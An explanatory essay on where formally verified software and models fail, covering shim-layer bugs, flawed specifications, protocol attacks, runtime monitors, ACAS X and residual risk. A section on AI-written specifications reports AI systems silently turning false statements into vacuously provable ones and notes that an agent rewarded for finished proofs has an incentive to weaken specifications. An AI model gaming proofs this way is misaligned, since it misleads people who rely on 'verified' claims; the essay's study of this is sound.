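In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaProof Code* that they had used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging service Signal's unmodified library, compiled for 64-bit ARM. One property is that stealing today's keys does not reveal past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and people guided the writing of the specifications. Readers have to trust the specifications and the model of the processor's instructions, which together are about 26,000 lines long. That is about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code, which is 8,700 lines according to *seL4*, a journal article by the kernel's developers.

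Libnanews' *Signal* points out that contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components. A component can satisfy a contract that describes only its outputs and still leak the key through its timing. This gap matters more when proving secrecy than when proving the absence of crashes.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether their specifications could detect real mistakes. They put two previously corrected defects back into the code, and the altered versions violated the properties. This is some evidence that the specifications fit their purpose. But two known defects are a small sample, and the test cannot show whether the specifications would detect a kind of mistake nobody has thought of.

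## How have formally verified systems failed?

Researchers have searched for bugs in software already proved correct. The largest such study of its time, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server, even when some of them crash. Chapar stores data so that nobody should see an effect without its cause.

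The researchers read the code and the specifications. They also ran the servers on a network and file system that misbehaved in ways operating systems allow, for example by duplicating messages or writing only part of a file. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs reported in unverified systems.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The search found none in the protocols, the rules that servers follow to stay in agreement, although it lasted more than eight months and specifically included the protocols.

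### Where verified code meets the rest of the system

Each of the 11 shim-layer bugs came from a premise that the verified code relied on and that was false of its surroundings:

| False premise | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a client's whole request | Verdi | The server crashed |
| Text from clients never contains the characters that separate commands | Verdi | The server took one command for several |
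| The log on disk never ends in the middle of an entry | Verdi | A server that had crashed while writing crashed again at every restart |
| It is safe to erase the old snapshot of the data before saving the new one | Verdi | A crash between the two steps lost data |
| If a snapshot won't open, there isn't one | Verdi | A restarted server silently ignored earlier operations |
| Updates always fit into a buffer and a network packet (two bugs) | Verdi | Servers crashed or stopped answering after one of them fell behind |
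| The program never runs out of stack memory | Verdi | The leading server crashed |
| The network never delivers a message twice | Chapar | An old value overwrote a newer one |
| The network never loses a message | Chapar | Some updates never reached a server |
| A message that fails to send leaves nothing behind | Chapar | Leftover data corrupted later messages |

The duplicated message broke causal consistency, the property Chapar was designed to guarantee. In a test, one client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply". The network then delivered the "NA" update a second time, and the server applied it again. A third client could now read "Reply" but found "NA" instead of "Request".

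Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if communication has the properties stated in their model. This is correct, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, a protocol that does not guarantee that each message is delivered exactly once, so the system's own design violated that condition. The developers suggested several repairs, including acknowledging messages and giving up UDP.

Of these bugs, the stack overflow came closest to the verified code. It crashed a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, and each call used more memory, so it failed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. It was correct as a mathematical function, because mathematical functions do not use memory. The researchers saw no easy fix, since the proof would have to track memory use.

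Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Neither Verdi's developers nor Chapar's had tried to prove that their servers keep answering, and a server that never answers doesn't violate a proof that its answers are correct. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had also proved that every message fits into a packet, which rules out one of Verdi's problems.

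Compilers show the same pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

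In CompCert, one of those compilers, the researchers found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, the part that first processes the source program. In one case, the compiled program gave the wrong result when it compared −1 with a value of 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover the number conversions involved.

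The middle end of a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster. Csmith, a random program generator, exposed middle-end bugs in all the other compilers tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle end after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence, because Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs. It is weaker evidence about features that Csmith did not generate at the time, such as floating-point arithmetic and recursion.

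Firefox and Linux use HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that the library's developers twice had to correct a specification in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library's 135,000 lines of generated code to different platforms. Bhargavan helped develop HACL*, but many outsiders have reviewed and tested the code.

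Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A single programming mistake can make unverified code violate a property, but a verified component can violate its proved property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

### What the models left out

Yang and colleagues found two more CompCert bugs, which came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function holds a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but CompCert generated it with −44,432. The model put no limit on the number because the developers expected the assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, to reject any that were out of range. The assembler did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

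Two security protocols had more serious omissions. The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol of 1978 lets two participants, usually called Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity by exchanging encrypted random numbers. The teaching note *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* says the protocol was meant to guarantee that when Bob receives the last message, Alice sent it, and that only Alice and Bob know Bob's number.

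In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, who co-invented the protocol, published BAN logic, a logic for reasoning about what participants are entitled to believe. The protocol is sound according to this logic, since Alice and Bob each end up believing that the random numbers are secrets they share. But the logic assumes that participants are honest. It also reasons about beliefs, and *A semantics for BAN logic* points out that every participant's beliefs may be wrong, so judging a protocol requires looking at the world outside those beliefs.

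*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed, seventeen years after the protocol appeared, that an intruder could impersonate someone else without breaking the encryption. The model had left out the dishonest insider, a participant with whom Alice willingly starts an exchange and who misuses her replies to convince Bob that he is dealing with Alice.

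*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how Lowe found the attack with FDR, a model checker that searches every state a model can reach. He repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to one message, so that Alice can tell whose reply she is reading. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system. A model checker can search only systems of limited size, so Lowe also proved that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too.

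Two years before Lowe's attack, the survey *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols* compared BAN logic with its rivals and concluded that no existing method could rigorously prove a protocol secure, so it would be unfair to say that experts had certified the original protocol as secure.

The second case is WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays private and that the handshake confirms the identity of both sides. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found a flaw that let attackers undermine the encryption without violating either property.

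*Key Reinstallation Attacks* traces the problem to the proofs not modeling when a device should install the key, or start using it. A device could install the same key more than once. Each time, it reset the counter that supplies a new number for every encrypted message, so it reused old numbers with the same key. This can reveal what the messages contain, even though the handshake still keeps the key secret.

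Device makers could patch the flaw, but for some time nobody could prove that the patches were sufficient. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got around their own countermeasures, and they proposed better ones. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. It combines the handshake with the encryption of data and lets an attacker exploit reused numbers. The attacks appear in the model when the countermeasures are left out, and the paper proves that certain countermeasures prevent both those attacks and a much larger class within the model. The WPA2 standard runs to more than three thousand pages, which helps explain why earlier work had modelled the handshake separately.

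### Wrong specifications and missing proofs

In the failures described so far, a valid proof relied on false or incomplete assumptions about the system's environment. In other cases, the specification was wrong or too weak, or the proof was unfinished.

A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server that doesn't recognise repeats might carry out the same payment twice. IronFleet's code recognised repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

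In Chapar, a sample program was meant to check that anyone who sees a post announcing a new photo can also see the photo. By mistake, it checked for the post a second time instead. That check could never fail, so the program passed whether or not the photo was visible. The developers agreed to correct it.

All three bugs in verification tools were in IronFleet's. Its developers had packaged the theorem prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. A build tool read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the second, which reported the crash. Together these two bugs let any program pass, even one that asserted a falsehood. The third bug made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. None of the bugs was in the part of the tools that checks proofs, and the developers fixed all three.

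Libcrux, a newer cryptographic library from Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, had a similar gap between what the project reported and what its tools checked. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) lists bugs in the library and criticizes Cryspen for advertising it as formally verified, with "the highest level of assurance". Bhargavan replied that people had found bugs only in unverified code and that the project documents which modules it has verified.

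In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method designed to withstand quantum computers. The error affected every decompression step in encryption and decryption. A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed, but the build settings made the verifier accept that module's proofs without checking them. The project's status page still listed the module as verified. By Symbolic Software's account, the error had been there since the first version, 18 months earlier. This is one side of a dispute, but the code is public, so anyone can check the claim about the build settings.

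The most detailed public audit of this kind concerns SP1 Hypercube, which runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so that other people need not run it again. SP1 uses a set of equations for each RISC-V instruction, and every step of the program has to satisfy them. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had various problems:

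- Three instructions had no theorem at all.
- The theorems for six instructions that load data from memory relied on unfinished proofs, which Lean lets users mark and leave for later. Four of these theorems also had the wrong specification. They described loading one byte, whereas the instructions load two or four.
- One theorem, about a comparison instruction, had contradictory premises. Because of a copying error, it assumed both that a certain value was 0 and that it was 1, so it would have held whatever the equations were.
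- One theorem, about a jump instruction, assumed away the inputs for which SP1 was wrong.

The jump instruction adds two numbers and must then set the last binary digit of the sum to 0, so a sum of 1,001 should send the program to address 1,000. SP1 left out the second step and rejected 1,001 because it is not a multiple of 4. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, and a comment in the code said this could be proved later. Engineers found the bug by running the standard RISC-V tests. The bug prevented SP1 from handling some valid programs but did not let it certify a false result. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

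The comparison instruction had always worked correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once somebody removed the wrong premise. Alex Hicks found this problem and the wrong specifications with the help of an AI agent, which listed every theorem's goal and assumptions and judged whether they were reasonable.

### When AI writes the specification

The two bugs in lean-zip, the AI-written compression library, were outside the scope of its proofs, like most of those in the older systems. The archive reader crashed because it tried to reserve as much memory as the size recorded in a file, whereas the ordinary unzip program checks that size first. According to kirancodes.me, the theorems and documentation had been removed beforehand so that the AI agent searching for bugs would not know the code had been verified. The agent still judged lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases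 it had analysed.

The main theorem about lean-zip at least states a property that users want. The risk is greater when an AI system also writes the model and the specification and nobody reviews them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence of this from several studies. Their company sells this sort of review as part of its verification services, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the examples are easy to follow.

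In one study, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a widely used distributed database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code, so a proof about it, even if valid, would mainly apply to the protocol as described in the paper. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept a server's old votes after the server changed its vote, whereas the real code overwrites them. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

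Another study gave AI systems false mathematical statements to translate into Lean. One was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated it with x as a whole number, zero or greater. No such x satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the translated statement is provable. The translation looks faithful, and Lean would rightly accept a proof of it. The study found such silent corrections in all the specialised translation systems it tested, and they were worst in the systems that translated true statements best.

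Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In a study of program specifications, those written by AI left out assumptions about inputs, allowed wrong outputs and ruled out correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

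This last figure matters because other studies also rely on AI judges. *VeriBench* (2026) used a Claude model to compare theorems written by coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, with reference theorems. The agents scored at most 0.105 for equivalence. *VeriBench* concludes that stating the right theorem is at least as hard for these agents as proving it, but describes the comparison as an estimate. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies the difficulty of judging specifications as the main obstacle to AI-written verified code.

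Proof attempts expose some bad specifications. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's AI prover, run on the 189 specifications in a benchmark from Berkeley and Meta, proved 160 correct and 23 false. If code does not satisfy its specification, an attempted proof fails and somebody has a reason to investigate. Making a specification too weak causes no such failure, because it makes the proof easier. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs therefore has an incentive to weaken the specification.

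Engineers can also close the gap between a model and the code. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks and stated that the proof did not cover the code. It later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. The modelling had already exposed a design bug within a few weeks, before anyone had written the code.

These counts come from benchmarks, not from systems in use, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI-written specification has caused harm. They still suggest that readers should give the word "verified" on its own less credit than they used to. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people could once assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because proofs took so much work, researchers had reputations to protect, and other experts reviewed the best-known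 systems and built on them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine, and he wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of just calling a system "verified".

### Why there is no reliable failure rate

The best evidence that verification works is that researchers looked for certain kinds of bugs in verified software and found none, which is hard to explain by luck. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, while a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs in CompCert, but found some in every other compiler they tested.

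These findings do not show how much more reliable a whole system becomes. Protocol bugs made up 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, or about 2 percent, although some may have been unusually serious. Most of the others were in data storage and management tools, which the small verified prototypes largely lacked. Fonseca and colleagues warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were large products with many users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected even to comparing the protocol bugs, arguing that a fair test would give developers using different methods the same resources and see who produced the most reliable software.

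A failure rate would also need an agreed way of counting failures. SP1's comparison instruction worked correctly even though its proof was worthless. IronFleet's developers did not accept that their specification had a bug. seL4's theorem does not cover the secrets that can leak through timing, and the braking software at Warsaw worked as designed. A count of unmet requirements would include both of these last two cases, but a count of broken theorems would not.

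The denominator, the number of verified systems, is just as uncertain. Nobody has a full list, and the SP1 audit shows that even "62 verified instructions" can mean 51. The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people have looked. The search for bugs in CompCert used six years of processor time, while many verified programs have probably had no independent search. Any average from the older cases would be a poor guide to AI-written proofs, which come from a different process and get less review.

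For an engineer, the record is more useful as a guide to where to look for bugs. Almost all the bugs in the distributed systems were in the specification, the shim layer and the auxiliary tools, which usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for those parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They wrote the tests after finding the bugs, so the figure doesn't predict how many unknown bugs the tests would catch. The tests missed the stack overflow, the photo check that could never fail and the verifier that reported success when interrupted.

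## When does a proved property carry over to the real system?

Chapar's proof did not protect its users from duplicated messages, because the real network did something the model ruled out. The slow valve undermined the water tank's proof in the same way. These cases suggest a condition for relying on a proof, which is that the real system never does anything the model rules out. This condition is enough for some conclusions about the real system but not for others.

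### The transfer condition

A behaviour, here, is a record of how the quantities in the model change during one run, such as the water level at every reading. Suppose that two statements are true:

1. Every behaviour of the real system is a behaviour of the model.
2. Every behaviour of the model is safe.

If every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the model, and every behaviour of the model is safe, then every behaviour of the real system is safe.

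The formal proof shows that the model has the property. For the property to carry over, the real system must also correspond to the model. For systems in which software controls physical equipment, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) requires that the real system reach only states that the model reaches. A controller that fills a tank more cautiously than the model permits, or checks the level more often, meets this condition, but one that checks less often may not.

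For any single property, the condition is stricter than necessary. If water enters the tank at 1.5 litres a second instead of 2, the tank does something that the original model excludes, but the floor stays dry. Engineers need the full condition if they want every safety property to carry over, because if the real system can do something that the model excludes, the safety property "this never happens" is true of the model and false of the system.

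For a claim that something *can* happen to carry over, the inclusion has to run in the opposite direction, so that the real system can do everything the model can. Suppose the model lets water enter at any rate from 0 to 2 litres a second, so that the tank can fill. If someone has welded the real valve shut, the rate is always 0. The model allows that rate, but the real tank cannot fill.

Claims that something will eventually happen need the extra premise that the real system never stops for good. Suppose that in the model the tank always fills eventually, but the real controller freezes with the valve shut when the tank is half full. The model also reaches the half-full state, so engineers who compare only the states reached will find no mismatch, even though the real tank never fills. They could compare complete runs instead, but they would still need the premise, and no finite record can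 establish it. A deadline makes the claim easier to check, because "the tank is full within five minutes" fails at a definite moment. Engineers can then add a clock to the model and treat the claim as a safety property.

The first statement is about a physical object, so only evidence from the world can support it. Mitsch and Platzer call it "an annoying fact of physics" that there is never quite a perfect model of the real system, but the transfer condition does not require one. The model has to include everything the real system does, and it may also include things the system never does.

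### Leaving room for the unknown

A model is a sound abstraction if it includes everything the real system can do, even if it also includes things the system never does. Engineers usually build one with nondeterminism, which means the model lists several things that may happen next without specifying which one will or how likely each is. They then need to know only the longest time a valve could take to close, not the exact time.

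We can build a model of this kind for the repaired tank from the first section, which has a threshold of 94 litres. In the model, the valve may take any time from 0 to 2 seconds to close, and water may enter at any rate up to 2 litres a second until it does.

Other limits call for other thresholds. Suppose the tank holds C litres, water enters at no more than q litres a second, readings are at most s seconds apart and the valve closes within d seconds. If the controller sends the closing signal at the first reading of T litres or more, that reading is below T + qs, because the one before it was below T. At most qd more litres enter while the valve closes, so the highest safe threshold is

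T = C − q(s + d).

| What the model allows | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| The valve shuts at once | 98 litres |
| The valve takes up to 2 seconds | 94 litres |
| The valve takes up to 2 seconds, and the controller may miss one reading | 92 litres |
| The valve takes up to 2 seconds, and the inflow may reach 3 litres a second | 91 litres |
| The valve takes up to 5 seconds | 88 litres |
| The valve takes any length of time | None |

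The original threshold of 97 left a litre to spare, which the repaired tank at 94 does not.

The weaker assumption reduces how much water the household can store. If the threshold is 94 and the real valve shuts at once, filling stops between 94 and 96 litres, so at least 4 litres of the tank are never used. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the model sets no limit on the delay. Such a model certainly includes the real valve, but nothing useful follows from it.

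A proof doesn't need to limit errors that can only help the property hold. Mitsch and Platzer's most detailed tank model limits the sensor error, how slow the clock may run, and the factor by which the inflow may exceed the command. But it lets the tank drain at any rate, even through a leak, because draining cannot make it overflow.

### Checking the model during operation

Engineers can rarely be sure in advance that a system will behave as its model allows. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method generates monitors that check whether it does while the system is running.

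Their main example is also a water tank. At least once every ε seconds, the controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The rule f ≤ (m − x)/ε prevents the level from passing the maximum m before the next decision. One can prove in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m.

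To get a monitor, the prover starts from a different claim, that *at least one* run of the model leads from the previous observation to the latest one. This is false for most pairs of observations, so no general proof exists. The prover breaks the claim down until only arithmetic conditions on the readings remain, and the monitor evaluates these during operation. If x⁺ is the new level and t is the time since the previous observation, the conditions are

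−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose m is 100 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 99 litres. The controller may then let in at most half a litre a second. If it chooses a quarter of a litre a second and the level 2 seconds later is 99.5 litres, the observation fits the model. A level of 99.6 litres is still safe but does not fit the model, so the monitor raises an alarm.

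By the main theorem, the latest observed state is safe if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive observations satisfies the monitor. The theorem therefore covers only what the system has done so far, not everything it could do. The proof joins the observed pairs into a single run of the model, and all runs of the model are safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the observed state as inheriting the safety proof.

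This result is modest on its own, because anyone who can read the water level can see whether it is below the maximum. The method is more useful for acting early. A second kind of monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a bad command with a safe one, so a verified model can protect equipment whose control software nobody has verified. A third kind checks whether a command would keep the system safe until the next observation even if the physics differed from the model by a stated amount.

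All of this depends on adequate sensing, because the monitor needs a value for every quantity that the model changes. If sensors are imprecise, the monitor has to check whether any true values within the sensor error could explain the readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can only partly measure. There must also be a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model between observations, because Mitsch and Platzer write that safety guarantees are impossible without one.

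The system must also have a safe fallback, such as draining the tank. But the proof that the fallback is safe uses the model that has just failed. Draining helps after an unexpected inflow only if the drain still works and removes water faster than it enters. Some systems have no simple fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot brake to a halt as a car often can.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated their tank with a check every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller's command would have added too much water, so the command monitor made the tank drain instead. At 12 seconds, an extra inflow began that was not in the model. By the time the model monitor detected it at the next check, the inflow had added a tenth of the maximum level. The tank still had room for this water, and Mitsch and Platzer note that the fallback worked because the disturbance was small.

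The original tank, with its threshold of 97 litres and a valve that actually takes 2 seconds to close, would not have had room. Suppose the triggering reading is 98.5. According to the model, the next reading should also be 98.5. By then another 2 litres have entered and the tank has overflowed, so the alarm is correct but late. The same happens whenever the triggering reading is above 98. If the reading is exactly 97, the alarm comes at 99, half a second before the water reaches the top.

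Even the repaired tank leaves no room to respond to an alarm. If its valve jams open, the first 2 seconds of inflow after the signal look like an ordinary slow closing. The monitor can detect the jam only at the third reading after the signal, when 6 litres have entered and the level is at least 100. Suppose the household adds a backup valve that closes within 1 second of an alarm. The reading that triggers the signal is below T + 2, then 6 litres enter before the alarm and up to 2 more before the backup closes. To keep the level below 100, the threshold T has to fall to 90. The monitor therefore reduces the usable capacity by another 4 litres, and the calculation still assumes that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second.

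A monitor is also software and can have bugs. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues generated verified executable programs from verified models and tried them on ordinary robot hardware. This left open whether the model of the physical surroundings was faithful, which the monitors check during operation.

### Advice that prevents mid-air collisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. ACAS X chooses its advice mainly from a very large table of scores, which was too complex to verify directly.

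In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe. Their model represents the pilot nondeterministically. After the advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more, and may climb faster than the advice requires. They proved in KeYmaera X that following the advice from within the safe region never leads to a near collision. In the strict version of the region, the advice has to remain safe if the pilot follows it forever. A more lenient version accepts advice that later advice can still correct.

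The work took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the calculation of an explicit safe region. But the regions do not depend on a particular version of the table, so researchers can reuse them when it changes.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the table's advice for its 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. This took 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition but other available advice would have met it. They found about 15 billion counterexamples to the strict condition among the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force. They found between 32 million and 899 million to the lenient condition, depending on how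 quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react.

In one counterexample to the strict condition, two aircraft 4,000 feet apart approach head-on at a combined 200 feet a second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute, while the other aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute. If both continue, the intruder passes about 560 feet below the other aircraft 20 seconds later. But the table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the intruder passes only about 30 feet above. Later advice could still prevent such a close pass. The developers had independently found the same problem in simulation and were correcting it.

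Most counterexamples are less alarming than one would expect from their number. ACAS X delays disruptive advice to avoid bothering pilots unnecessarily, and when the researchers tested many of the strict counterexamples on the full system, later advice resolved many, but not all, of them. The proved conditions are also sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so advice that fails them may still be safe. The counterexamples were useful mainly because they gave the developers specific encounters to test.

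The result that advice within a region is safe depends on assumptions about people and aircraft. One is that the pilot responds within a set delay, which is 5 seconds for first advice and 3 for strengthened advice in the ACAS X specification. Engineers cannot assume that pilots will comply, because other advice may conflict with the system's. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting advice. The comparison with the table also assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it covers only the combinations stored in the table, whereas the real system calculates values between them.

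The model also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, which excludes any manoeuvre. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, called this assumption rigid and replaced it with a two-player game. In some versions the intruder may change its vertical speed, and in one it may turn to a limited extent. They still need to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

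This brings the model closer to real encounters but changes the guarantee. The earlier theorem covers every way of following the advice, while the theorems about the game show only that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, which the pilot can fail to choose.

### Testing whether the system fits the model

Engineers use conformance testing to look for differences between a model and the real system before they rely on a proof about the model. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats this as a search for the inputs that make the outputs of the two differ most. Engineers start both in the same conditions and give them the same inputs. They get a measure of how close the two are, instead of a simple pass or fail.

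Engineers can also use the measurements to build a model that allows all the behavior they measured. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) starts with equations for the system and adds ranges for disturbances and errors. The method then searches for the smallest ranges for which every measurement falls within the set of outputs the model allows at that moment. Very wide ranges would make the model useless for proofs, like the model of the valve with no limit on its delay. Lützow and Althoff applied the method to data from a real vehicle.

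If the model's set of possible outputs always contains the real output, safety properties about the output at any single moment carry over, but properties that connect several moments may not. Suppose each run of a model keeps a tank's level constant at some value between 40 and 60 litres. A real tank whose level jumps from 40 to 60 and back is always within the model's range, although no run of the model jumps like that. Stronger kinds of conformance transfer more properties, but they are harder to establish. Some require engineers to observe the system's internal state, and others require the model to reproduce each complete sequence of outputs.

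Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that finite measurements can confirm conformance only for the samples taken. The more recent *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee that the model contains the real behaviour. On a test bench for car brakes, a single model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants. When engineers changed a part, they could widen the model's ranges immediately and narrow them after new measurements.

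The researchers also proved that if the models of separate parts conform, the combined model does too, whether the parts are connected in sequence, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The statistical guarantee for the whole system then follows from those for its parts, so engineers don't have to test every combination. For a system with five parts, each available in four versions, they need to analyse only 5 × 4 = 20 versions rather than 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

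*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes conformance testing for systems with machine-learned components. Engineers would test whether the whole system follows explicit traffic rules and physical constraints, instead of relying only on the accuracy of the learned component's predictions. A violation would show them which assumption to correct.

Lützow and colleagues claim that their guarantees extend even to untested conditions. This is plausible for a new combination of speed and load within the range of the tests, but much less so for conditions unlike any the engineers measured, because they cannot tell from the data how wide the ranges would have to be. Measuring a new valve a thousand times gives good evidence about new valves but little about one that has rusted for ten years. At Thule, no number of tests with aircraft would have shown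 engineers how the radar responded to the moon.

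## How much doubt should remain after a proof?

Measurements of the tank's valve cannot show that the model allows everything the valve will ever do. Someone deciding whether to install the tank can still ask how likely the floor is to get wet despite the proof. The residual doubt is that probability, given the proof and all the other evidence. In systems that need extreme reliability, most of this doubt usually comes from the chance that the argument for safety is wrong.

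### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine an expert report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound", and P(X | A) for the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

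Suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The formula gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is about ten thousand times the report's figure, and 99.99 percent of it comes from doubt about the argument. Refining the analysis to lower the report's figure to 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference to the total.

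A formal proof is the limiting case. If its premises are true and its steps are valid, the system cannot violate the requirement. P(X | A) is therefore 0, but the second term is still 10⁻⁵.

Nobody knows precisely the two numbers in that term. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For unreviewed proofs about software, one in a thousand may be too low, since 11 of the 62 SP1 instructions announced as verified lacked a sound, complete proof. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong".

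The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who learns a proof is wrong still doesn't know whether the system fails often or hardly ever. SP1's comparison instruction worked even though its proof was worthless, but the tank with the slow valve overflows every time it fills.

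When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument suggests a higher risk, because almost any other value is higher. When the claimed risk is 10 percent, the true risk could just as well be lower, and the correction would be small anyway. Ord and colleagues add that the correction is worth making only when the stakes are very high. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

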